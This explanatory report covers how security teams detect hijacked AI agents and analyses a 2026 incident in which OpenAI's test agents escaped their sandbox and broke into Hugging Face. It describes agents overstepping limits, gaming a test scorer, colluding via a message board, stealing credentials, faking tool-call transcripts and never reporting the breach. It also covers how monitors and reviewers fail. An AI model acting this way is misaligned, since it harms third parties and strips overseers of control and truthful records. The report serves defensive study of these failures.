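Hijacked agents should be more visible to security teams at the companies that run them. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (August 2026), Fishbein reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many companies, found that about 73,000, or 0.43%, involved AI tools, and sorted those by what had actually happened.

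| Category | Share | Approximate number of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: legitimate activity that matched a rule | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Genuine risk: unsafe use, but no break-in | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 |

Fishbein's employer, Intezer, sells software that investigates alerts automatically, so it benefits from the finding that AI produces many false alarms. The numbers are still plausible and consistent with the earlier calculation, in which only about 1% of a good monitor's alerts were correct.

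These figures also cover more than coding agents, although Capstone Technologies Group applies the 94.1% specifically to coding agents. They include alerts about employees who connect chatbots to company accounts, and about phishing emails that use the names of AI companies as bait. Fishbein found that none of the confirmed attacks in Intezer's count came from a company's own agent. Most were these phishing emails.

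That zero is weak evidence that hijackings are rare. A hijacked agent that triggered no rule would not appear in the 73,000 alerts. If it did trigger one, the alert might be among the 68,700 that Intezer classed as noise, particularly if the agent's commands resembled a developer's.

Fishbein reports that AI-related alerts rose 685%, or nearly eightfold, from February to June. The article describes this in one place as growth in AI's share of all alerts and in another as growth in their number, and it also mentions 18-fold growth over six months. Companies adopted more AI tools during this time, so the increase doesn't mean that agents became more dangerous.

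Intezer's system closed 81.7% of these alerts automatically, escalated 5.4% to an analyst and marked the rest for follow-up. It had judged only 79.8% to be benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9%, about 1,400 alerts, without that verdict, and some of those may have needed further review. Intezer advertises that its product escalates fewer than 2% of all alerts, which suggests that alerts about AI need a person's attention more than twice as often as alerts overall.

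### Why an agent's work looks like an intruder's

A host sensor's rules match behaviour that used to be rare on an ordinary employee's machine, but coding agents have made some of it routine. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined one week of rule matches that coding agents caused on customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Sophos, which sells security software, counted the affected machines separately for rules that block an action and rules that silently record it.

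| Type of rule | Most common categories |
|---|---|
| Rules that block | Credential Access 56.2%, Execution 28.8% |
| Rules that record silently | Evasion 38.5%, Command and Control 34.0%, Execution 11.1% |

The table of tactics worked out on paper gave host sensors a rating of "most" for both Credential Access and Execution. The sensors record this activity, as predicted, but so much of it now comes from harmless agents that the record alone is weak evidence of an attack. In the experiments with AI defenders, password guessing was the most common identifiable clue to an intrusion. A similar clue on a developer's machine could come from an agent testing a login page.

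Agents also switch tools when a security control blocks them, as human intruders do. In one of Sophos' examples, Codex tried to download the Python programming language from its official website using a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and the host sensor blocked it. After several more attempts, Codex switched to another such tool, and the sensor blocked that too. Switching tools used to be good evidence that a person was at the keyboard, because a simple malicious script would usually have stopped at the first failure, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

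Severity ratings don't help much in telling attacks from harmless activity. One rule at one of Intezer's customers produced 55% of all the alerts with a "critical" verdict. The rule mistook a standard Windows program for a tool that an intruder was copying between machines, when a coding agent was setting up its working environment. The installer for Anthropic's desktop app also set off a ransomware alert at several companies.

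The host sensor also attributes the agent's actions to the employee, because the agent runs on that person's machine with that person's permissions. Fishbein points out that commands an employee knows nothing about used to suggest that an attacker had taken over the machine. Now, when an employee tells an analyst that they didn't run a command, their agent may have run it. Fishbein recommends running agents in a separate container or virtual machine, which limits what they can reach and makes their activity easier to distinguish from the employee's.

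### The agent-log fields that would settle it

In most of these cases, an analyst could learn much more from a few fields in the agent log. The first three examples below come from Sophos and the last from Fishbein. The harmful explanations are hypothetical.

| What the host sensor recorded | Harmless explanation | Harmful explanation | Useful fields in the agent log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser tool decrypted saved browser credentials | The user asked the agent to automate a website | A web page told the agent to collect passwords | The user's request and the pages the agent had read |
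| An agent tried one download tool after another | It needed Python for its task | An attacker told it to fetch malware | The address, the error messages and the reasoning |
| An agent tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder | The user wanted a program to start automatically | Somebody wanted a lasting foothold | The request and the script's contents in the tool call |
| An agent copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file | It needed one access token | Somebody wanted all of them | The reasoning and every later tool call that touched the file |

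Sophos could not confirm what the startup script was for because it did not have the script's contents. If the agent wrote the script through a tool call, the contents would be in that call's input, which Claude Code's exported trace omits by default.

To find the right session among thousands, the analyst needs a log with a session identifier, the time of each tool call and the ID of the process it started, which can be matched to the host sensor's alert. The text of earlier tool results is probably the next most useful field, because it would contain any instruction that an outsider had planted. The user's request is also useful because the analyst can compare the action with it. The agent's reasoning is less reliable, since a hijacked agent may describe a theft as a routine part of the job, as the planted prompt did in AgentSight's trial.

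A record of permissions should also help, but many developers turn off the agent's approval requests. The log can then show what the agent did, but not whether a person approved it. Fishbein found that agents running this way were both the main real risk in the data and the largest single source of false alarms, so exempting them to reduce false alarms is especially risky.

An action with an innocent explanation can still be unsafe. The agent that copied the whole keychain was apparently looking only for a token, but for a while every password on the machine was in a temporary file. The team could see from the agent log that nobody intended a theft, and would still have good reason to block the command next time.

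### Which of its own agents OpenAI monitors

OpenAI has the agent log, the model and the machines for its internal agents, so it has far more to work with than a company that buys access to a model. In March 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) described a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking, at its highest reasoning setting, looked for misaligned behaviour in the company's coding agents. According to AI News, OpenAI prioritised internal agents partly because they could reach the code for their own safeguards and might, in theory, influence how the company trains later models.

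OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face incident, acknowledges that this monitoring had focused on internal use of the company's frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model earns rewards for its results). The monitoring had left out some other training runs and some other uses of models with tools.

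OpenAI's August rules required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every other internal use of that model with tools. By 29 October, when it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

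The monitoring has four automated layers, followed by people:

1. Probes read the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it works, each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word).
2. A model reviews activity that the probes flag.
3. An investigative agent examines the cases that still look suspicious.
4. A further automated investigation takes on what remains.
5. People decide how to respond.

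The first layer uses probes to read the model's activations, which are not in an agent log. Only someone running the model can read its activations, so a company that rents a model could not build this layer itself. The probes may also matter more as written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, because they do not rely on that reasoning. The later layers examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

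In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaced concerning activity. If the activity seemed to breach a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and were otherwise expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system surfaced its activity, plus however long the probes took to notice it. That would have been soon enough to interrupt the quickest break-in on the Zero Energy range, which took more than five hours, but too late to stop an agent from sending out a stolen key.

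Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, tested the system as it stood on 21 July, before these changes, and found gaps in its coverage. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports METR's estimate that 99.2% of traffic from internal use of Codex was eligible for monitoring in the same period. For agents that reached OpenAI's stronger models through its general programming interface, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with a lot of uncertainty. A company that looked only at its official coding tool would have greatly overestimated its coverage.

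OpenAI's rules sort work partly by how capable the model is, which makes sense if the most capable models can do the most damage. These particular requirements would not cover a weaker agent with a password that grants extensive access, which could also do serious harm. OpenAI has added stronger isolation between its research systems and the internet, and is improving its collection of security logs. Both should help with activity that agent logs miss.

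### Where each view is blind

The same attack can be obvious to one of these organisations and invisible to another.

| Case | A provider that bans accounts | The security team at the affected company | OpenAI's internal monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has a provider's model write malware, then uses it by hand | The request and the code, not the break-in | The break-in, if a rule matches it, not the preparation | Nothing |
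| An outsider hijacks a company's coding agent | The session, under an honest customer's account | Commands that look like a developer's, unless the team also keeps agent logs | Nothing |
| An OpenAI agent attacks another company during a test | Nothing, unless the provider is OpenAI | The break-in, but perhaps not whose agent it was | The session, if the monitoring covers that test |
| An attacker runs a model on its own machines | Nothing | The break-in | Nothing |

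The published figures can't be combined into an overall detection rate because Anthropic counts accounts, Intezer counts alerts, and the estimates for OpenAI are shares of traffic. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. These tests and audits can reveal attacks that the monitors missed, which a count of alerts can't, but only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to record, simulate or look for.

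Providers and targets could estimate how many intrusions they both miss by comparing their lists of incidents. Suppose that over a year providers detect 50 intrusions by AI agents, targets detect 40, and 10 are on both lists. The targets then detected a fifth of the intrusions that the providers knew about. If they also detected a fifth of all intrusions, the total would be 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200. The two lists contain 80 different intrusions, so neither group would have detected the other 120.

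The estimate assumes that providers and targets detect intrusions independently. In practice, a careless attacker is probably easier for both to catch, which would put more intrusions on both lists and make the estimated total too low. Even a rough lower bound would be useful, but a provider could produce one only by matching banned accounts to break-ins at particular companies, and those companies would have to know that an AI agent was involved.

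## The 2026 OpenAI agent incident, seen from the operator's side

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A week later, agents took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI ran the agents, served the models and owned some of the systems under attack, so it could keep all four kinds of record. Agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since 12 May, but OpenAI did not begin shutting down the test until 19 July, 68 days later.

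OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, with a timeline of the main events in UTC. Missing monitors explain part of the delay, and much of the rest came from how people handled warnings they already had.

### The test environment

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the agents had no direct internet access but still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could download packages from the internet for an agent, and agents in many separate runs shared one login for it. It therefore connected agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart and gave them an indirect path to the internet.

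The July test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The two models that took part in the break-in were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The research model caused most of the damage.

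To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. It also left out the standing instructions it gives models in its products and the "auto-review" model that checks risky tool calls before they run. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the chain-of-thought monitors that already covered most of its internal coding agents did not run on these tests either, so no monitor was checking the agent logs for misbehaviour.

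### Five stages and the traces they left

OpenAI does not name the source of every entry in its timeline, so the last column of this table is based partly on what each kind of record normally contains.

| Stage | When | What the agents did | Records that held a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board | From 12 May, and again from 8 July | Left notes for each other in Artifactory | Agent logs; Artifactory's stored files and folders |
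| Internet access | From 26 May, and again from 8 July | Got Artifactory to send requests to outside sites for them | Agent logs; Artifactory's request records; network sensors that watched Artifactory's outgoing traffic |
| Administrator access | 26 June, 13 July and 19 July | Gained full rights over Artifactory and created accounts | Agent logs; Artifactory's lists of users and add-ons |
| Outside staging | 9–13 July | Kept files and stolen credentials in an outsider's storage account, and ran commands from a hacked application | Agent logs; the outside services' own records |
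| Cluster control | 19 July | Took over the machine beneath Artifactory, then the cluster it belonged to | Agent logs; host sensors; identity, cloud and cluster logs |

The earliest clear trace was in the agent logs. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task considered in its reasoning whether it could ask other agents by uploading a note, and then did so. The first security alert that OpenAI describes came 46 days later. This fits the prediction that an operator's agent logs will contain evidence before host or network sensors do, but that evidence is of little use if no monitor reads it.

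Artifactory's own records could have exposed the activity without any AI monitor. They work like a control-plane log, but a security team that collects logs only from its cloud and identity services would miss them. After the incident, OpenAI copied the part of Artifactory that had held July's main message board. About 1.2 million of its roughly 20 million entries belonged to the board. An initial look at the rest suggested that fewer than 5% of them came from ordinary package use. A simple hourly count of new entries would probably have shown that something was wrong.

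The agent logs had their clearest advantage during outside staging, when the agents broke into an application that somebody was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it to attack Hugging Face. Traffic between that application and Hugging Face did not need to cross OpenAI's network, so OpenAI's network sensors could at most have recorded the agents contacting the application. The agent logs contained the commands the agents sent to it.

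### Four warnings

OpenAI had at least four chances to notice what was happening.

| Date | What raised the warning | What staff did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Members of an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders responsible for incidents | Response |
| 27 June | A cybersecurity monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for services on many machines | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | Response |
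| 5 July | An alert followed an Artifactory outage | Found an intruder with administrator rights, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing | Detection was late and the response incomplete |
| 19 July | The same kind of tool detected unusual identity-related requests | Began stopping the test five and a half hours later | Detection was late and the response slow |

OpenAI does not say how the internal team made its May observation. The team may have been reading agent logs, which would make this the only one of the four warnings to come from the agent layer. Either way, people had correctly identified two of the most serious signs about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

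The clearest failure of response followed the alert on 27 June. The alert was for a port sweep, which belongs to Discovery, one of the stages that defenders in the AI ranges also tended to notice. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop. They may have thought the activity was part of the exercise, because the agents were supposed to hack things. But moving through OpenAI's network was not the agents' task, and they had created two accounts with administrator rights the evening before. Checking Artifactory's user list could have revealed those accounts and changed the decision.

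The third warning came as an ordinary outage, when the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. About nine days after the agents first gained administrator rights, responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised storage areas and add-ons that could run commands. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July.

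The repairs closed the routes OpenAI knew about and cleared the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again through a different weakness just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The research model had also gone through training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI found that this training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident. Rebuilding a server, which removes a human intruder's foothold, can't undo what a model has learned.

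Detection failed outright between 8 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face and for which OpenAI describes no alert. A rule could have matched some of the events. On 6 July, the rebuilt Artifactory rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, and on 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then found another way out through Artifactory. A blocked connection is a strong signal when the machine should have no reason to attempt one, and this signal would have been available more than a day before the break-in.

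Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July the monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03. At 14:43 agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. By 16:00 they controlled the machine running Artifactory, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. Responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37. If staff had followed the one-hour schedule that OpenAI has since adopted, they would have paused the work by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets.

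OpenAI moved faster once it understood the scale of the problem. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. The same day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had kept outside, which led them to connect the two incidents. OpenAI had recorded the whole family of research models as shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version running.

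OpenAI's technical report states that some early warnings "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its shorter summary from the same day uses "should". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, criticises the weaker wording and argues that nobody should dismiss models messaging each other or getting onto the internet. "Should" seems right, at least for 27 June, when staff already understood the main facts. More may come out about these decisions, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

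### Why the stolen sensor credentials matter

The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Tools of this kind had raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials or say what the credentials would have allowed.

Sensor credentials might let an intruder send false reports, read what the defenders know or switch a sensor off, depending on their permissions. Even credentials that only allow submitting reports could help an intruder hide real events among invented ones.

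The same store also held master keys for Artifactory, so anyone who got into the store could reach both a system under attack and the tool watching it. OpenAI might have counted the two as separate layers, but they shared a point of failure, and extra layers help little in that case, as the earlier calculation of missed attacks showed. Something similar happened in the AI ranges, where an unchanged password gave attackers control of the defenders' tool.

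The harm was limited this time because the alert came two hours and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets. If they had found the sensor credentials first, the alert might never have come. Storing these credentials separately, under a different administrator, would remove the shared weakness, as would immediately copying the sensors' reports to a place that the research environment cannot change. An agent log kept under separate control could also survive the loss of the sensors, but only if the agents cannot alter what goes into it.

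### What the METR and Redwood investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used July's main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

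Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent hundreds of assignments to others. Most agents were looking for a way to pass tasks they could not solve. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks under discussion were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The agents had already worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task. But they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the text.

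A monitor that reads only single sessions would miss much of this activity. One agent might download a file, post a credential and stop, and another might use that credential hours later for a different task. Brown and colleagues built their cross-session monitor for attacks split up like this. In this incident, the board would have been an even better place to look, because it held most of the agents' communication, much of it in readable text.

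Over 90% of the agents that had been active on the board before the attack joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of telling a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. An operator therefore can't count on agents to report one another.

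The investigation had significant limits:

- The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could study events only from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message board in May and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July.
- They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the research model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it took out nothing important without their noting it.
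- They estimate that their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts lack small pieces, partly because sandboxes sometimes reset.
- The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repair were outside their remit. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they did not check its claims.

The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had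 deliberately misled them, though they saw no sign of that.

These problems would also affect a live monitor built on a language model. If the monitor accepts an agent's explanation of its own actions, it could read the full transcript of an attack and not report it.

### Whether the agents altered the records

The agents wanted to change their transcripts because they thought the scoring program would read them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were clearly interested in tampering in at least 20% of the transcripts. An agent had faked part of a tool call in about 7% of them, or at least 96. The first method to spread could only add false text to a result. By 11 July, agents could hide the real result and then replace the command, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another.

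The tampering that the investigators found consisted of small tests. These were easy to spot because the agents did not try to disguise their reasoning and the setup steps appeared in the transcript. The investigators found no case up to 13 July in which an agent successfully changed an entry after the fact. They could not rule out subtler tampering, since a good enough forgery would not stand out.

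The transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators contained false results. In one, an agent appeared to tell the machine to print a word, and the transcript shows a different word coming back. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both can be true if OpenAI means only that no agent edited entries already in the log, or if its monitors read a different log, but OpenAI does not say which.

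An agent log can be complete and unedited and still be wrong about what the machine did. This is probably the incident's best argument for a second record from the host. A host sensor would list the process that actually ran, and a mismatch with the command in the agent log would be a strong reason for an alert. But the sensor would have to be out of the agent's reach. The agents had broken out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine in order to replace commands, so a sensor inside that machine could have been their next target.

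OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the cluster that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed the board in any important way, but they could not check.

### Would the reasoning monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

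The monitor would probably have flagged something, because the agents described what they were doing in plain words. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Even a fairly weak monitor should catch a sentence like that.

But the published claim doesn't establish that the monitor would have protected the first outside victim. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, so a page "more than a day" earlier could have come as late as 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been back on the internet for 52 hours and running commands inside the application on Modal for 20 hours. The page might have come much earlier, but OpenAI does not give its time or the activity that would have set it off.

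The test also had the benefit of hindsight, because OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour in this incident. Success therefore shows that the monitor can detect this attack, but the next one may look different. The outside test by Rein and Kaufman does not show whether the improved monitor would detect other attacks, because it did not cover that monitor.

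OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate for this monitor. The ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about 0.5% of 20,000 agents, staff would have to rule out 100 false alarms, each within 30 minutes. The real rate could be far lower, but it could also be higher because every agent in this test had been told to attack something, and the monitor would have to distinguish assigned attacks from unassigned ones. Many agents were also cheating in minor ways, so staff could have missed the important alerts among correct alerts about minor cheating.

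Paging staff does not by itself stop an agent either. On 27 June, staff received an alert, understood most of what it meant and let the test continue. The claim therefore depends as much on the new rule for pausing work as on the new monitor. The break-in would probably not have happened if both had been in place in early July, but it might have happened with the monitor alone.

### Would the action reviewer have caught it?

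The auto-review model reads tool calls that need special permissions before they run, and can block them or ask the user to confirm them. OpenAI ran it on recordings from the incident and found, in "preliminary experiments", that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. OpenAI does not say how many recordings it tested, how it chose them or what counted as dangerous, and it gives no false-alarm rate for these experiments.

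This would be a good result for an alarm. One flag is enough to draw attention to a session, so a reviewer that catches most dangerous actions would almost certainly raise an alert about each of these agents.

It is much weaker as a barrier. Suppose the reviewer blocks 90% of attempts at some dangerous step, and 50 agents each try it once. If its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks all of them is:

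0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

One success would have been enough, because the agents shared what worked. A real reviewer's errors are unlikely to be independent, since a reviewer that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it again. But the agents could vary their attempts, and a recording cannot show what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

The faked tool calls would also have made a reviewer's approval meaningless, because the machine could run a different command from the one the reviewer read. The reviewer would have had to catch the earlier steps that set up the substitution, or a host sensor would have had to detect that the command that ran differed from the one approved.

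OpenAI makes two other claims about its missing safeguards. It says that in a new test based on ExploitGym, adding its products' agent software and standing instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary, but that is a large effect for such a simple measure. OpenAI also says that its customer safeguards would have flagged the agents' high-risk responses as unsafe. This second claim is less impressive because the agents' assigned work was also hacking. A filter that flags all hacking would have made the test impossible to run, and its alerts would not have distinguished the escape from the assigned work.

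### The monitors OpenAI plans

OpenAI's August plan adds monitoring at every layer. The last column of the table is a judgement about which events from the incident each measure might have caught.

| Layer | Planned monitoring | Events it might have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Host | More sensors for unusual activity and for programs that gain extra privileges | Agents taking over the virtual machine on 9 July and the machine beneath Artifactory on 19 July |
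| Network | Alerts on attempts to get around restrictions, on data leaving and on unusual volumes | Internet access through Artifactory from 26 May; a private 731 MB file that came in the same way on 12 July |
| Control plane | A common minimum of identity, network and control-plane monitoring across all research environments | Changes of 19 July that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet |
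| Reasoning | Chain-of-thought monitors, with the goal of covering all work in which a model has tools | The first notes between agents on 12 May |
| Decoys and probes | Traps for intruders, and automatic tests of whether controls still work | Agents searching for credentials; gaps in the rebuilt Artifactory |

Artifactory doesn't fit in any of these rows, which is a weakness of any plan organized by layer. OpenAI removed it from the research sandboxes, but agents will always need some shared services, and their records need to be monitored too.

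The plan also adds prevention by requiring high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that breaching one layer should not be enough to get out. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing, and how the company had used its strongest models to attack them. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Such tests are meant to find these holes before other agents do, but the results also suggest that isolation will sometimes fail and that monitors will still be needed.

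OpenAI is building tools that can stop tests company-wide by type of agent or task. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if paged staff don't answer. The automatic stop would not have helped on 27 June, when staff answered and chose to continue. The rule requiring staff to pause unless they can prove a false alarm might have helped, but OpenAI describes it as applying to alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, and the June alert came from a cybersecurity tool. OpenAI says it is developing a common set of triggers for both kinds of alert, which will also specify who has the authority to stop a test.

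## The same intrusion seen from Hugging Face

While OpenAI's agents were in its systems, Hugging Face had no agent log and did not know whose agents they were. It had to rely on its own host and network sensors and control-plane logs. The agents first extracted secrets from one of its servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July 2026. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access.

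According to OpenAI, in those two and a half days agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process data sets), gained administrator rights over a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face published a short *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a much more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

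### Six stages and the controls they met

The times below come from OpenAI's report and from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. The traces are those that such steps normally leave, based partly on the detection rules that Elastic matched to this intrusion. The last column mostly follows Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, published by a company that sells security testing.

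| Stage | When (UTC) | Trace at Hugging Face | Preventive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 11 July, 04:38 (reading files) and 16:07 (running commands) | Host: a worker reads its own secrets, and later starts unusual programs | Held: a list of permitted web addresses. Missing: limits on local files and on code inside a data set's settings |
| Credential access | 11 July, from 04:38 | Host: reads of secrets. Control plane: requests for stored secrets and new login tokens | Missing: a block on workers fetching their machine's cloud credentials |
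| Privilege escalation | 11 July, 19:53 (full control of a machine) and 22:43 (administrator of several clusters) | Control plane: a new container with access to the whole machine's disk | Missing: a rule against such containers, and separate credentials for each cluster |
| Lateral movement | 11 July, from 21:23 | Control plane: new devices on the company's private network (VPN). Network: connections between systems | Missing: safe storage of the VPN key. Held: limits on changes to cloud systems |
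| Command traffic | From the evening of 11 July | Network: regular requests to public web services | Partly held: blocks on some direct outgoing traffic |
| Exfiltration | 11–13 July, including source code at 00:50 on 13 July | Network: uploads. Control plane: downloads from code repositories | Bypassed: a rule that admitted only VPN users to the code |

The agents got in through a service that opens data sets uploaded by users and returns their first rows. An agent first tried to make a worker fetch credentials from an internal cloud address, but the service blocked the request because the address was not on its list of permitted addresses. The agents then uploaded a data set whose settings pointed to a file on the worker's own machine. The service checked only web addresses against the list, so the worker opened the file and returned its own secrets.

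That step would have been hard for a host sensor to pick out because opening files was normal for the worker and it started no new program. Eleven and a half hours later, the agents found a way to run commands on a worker. A data-processing program that starts a command line is much more suspicious, but by then the agents had already taken the first credentials.

Later on Saturday, the agents took control of a whole machine less than four hours after running their first command, and of several clusters less than three hours after that. OpenAI puts the administrator access nearer midnight. The decisive weakness was a configuration error. Hugging Face had given several clusters the same credential, with the highest level of access, so the agents had to steal it only once to control them all.

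The agents also stole a key for signing login tokens, which let them create valid tokens. A control-plane log would record such a token as a legitimate identity. Where the token was used from would be a better clue, and ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has since added tools to flag tokens used from unexpected places.

A burst of new devices on the VPN may have been an even simpler clue. Hatagale counts 181 device enrolments during the campaign. OpenNMS (2026), a network-monitoring vendor, points out that a monitoring system can discover 181 new devices and still be useless if nobody has written a rule to raise an alarm. But noze interprets the same number as devices the agents could reach, in which case there may have been no such burst.

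### Command traffic through the target's own website

The agents controlled the compromised workers through a public data set on Hugging Face. A script on each worker checked the data set for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. If all 41 workers had run the script at once, they would have made about 29,500 requests an hour.

Traffic this regular is fairly easy to detect, but its destination was not suspicious, since Hugging Face workers are expected to contact Hugging Face. A rule that allowed traffic only to listed addresses would probably have permitted it. To block it, the company would have needed to restrict which data sets a worker could read and write.

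The agents also had other channels, including text-sharing sites and more than 100 single-use addresses at a service that records web requests. They switched channels whenever something blocked one. Noze notes that alarms based on a website's reputation would not have gone off, because these are ordinary services that developers use.

Hatagale counted 56 exfiltration actions among the roughly 17,600 total. In one case, the agents encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public data set. An alarm for unusually large transfers would probably have missed something that small, but the network records later let Hugging Face rule out bulk copying from an internal database.

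Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to security challenges, held in five data sets. That is consistent with OpenAI's report of four downloaded repositories, because those contained the company's own source code.

Some controls limited the damage. The agents proposed a change to a private repository, but it was never merged. Hatagale also reports that cloud permissions denied every real attempt to change something. However, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, as saying that the agents made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. The incident therefore did not test whether the permissions would stop a determined attempt at destruction.

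### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own security records. It uses a language model to separate real attacks from daily noise in these records, and says that correlating several signals revealed the compromise. This supports the prediction that a target will detect an outside agent from its host sensors, network sensors or control-plane logs.

But Hatagale and ZenML both report that the system connected the signals, rated the result too low and did not page the on-call team, which delayed the response. Noze reports instead that the signals were never correlated during the attack. The first account seems more likely because it agrees with the company's disclosure, which also lists a change in alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody "in minutes, any day of the week".

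Neither Hatagale nor ZenML gives the length of the delay. The times of the attack show how much it could have mattered:

- A response within three and a half hours of the first command would have come before the agents took full control of a machine.
- A response within six hours would still have come before they became administrators of several clusters.
- A response on Sunday afternoon, a full day after the first command, would have been too late for both but early enough to protect the source code.

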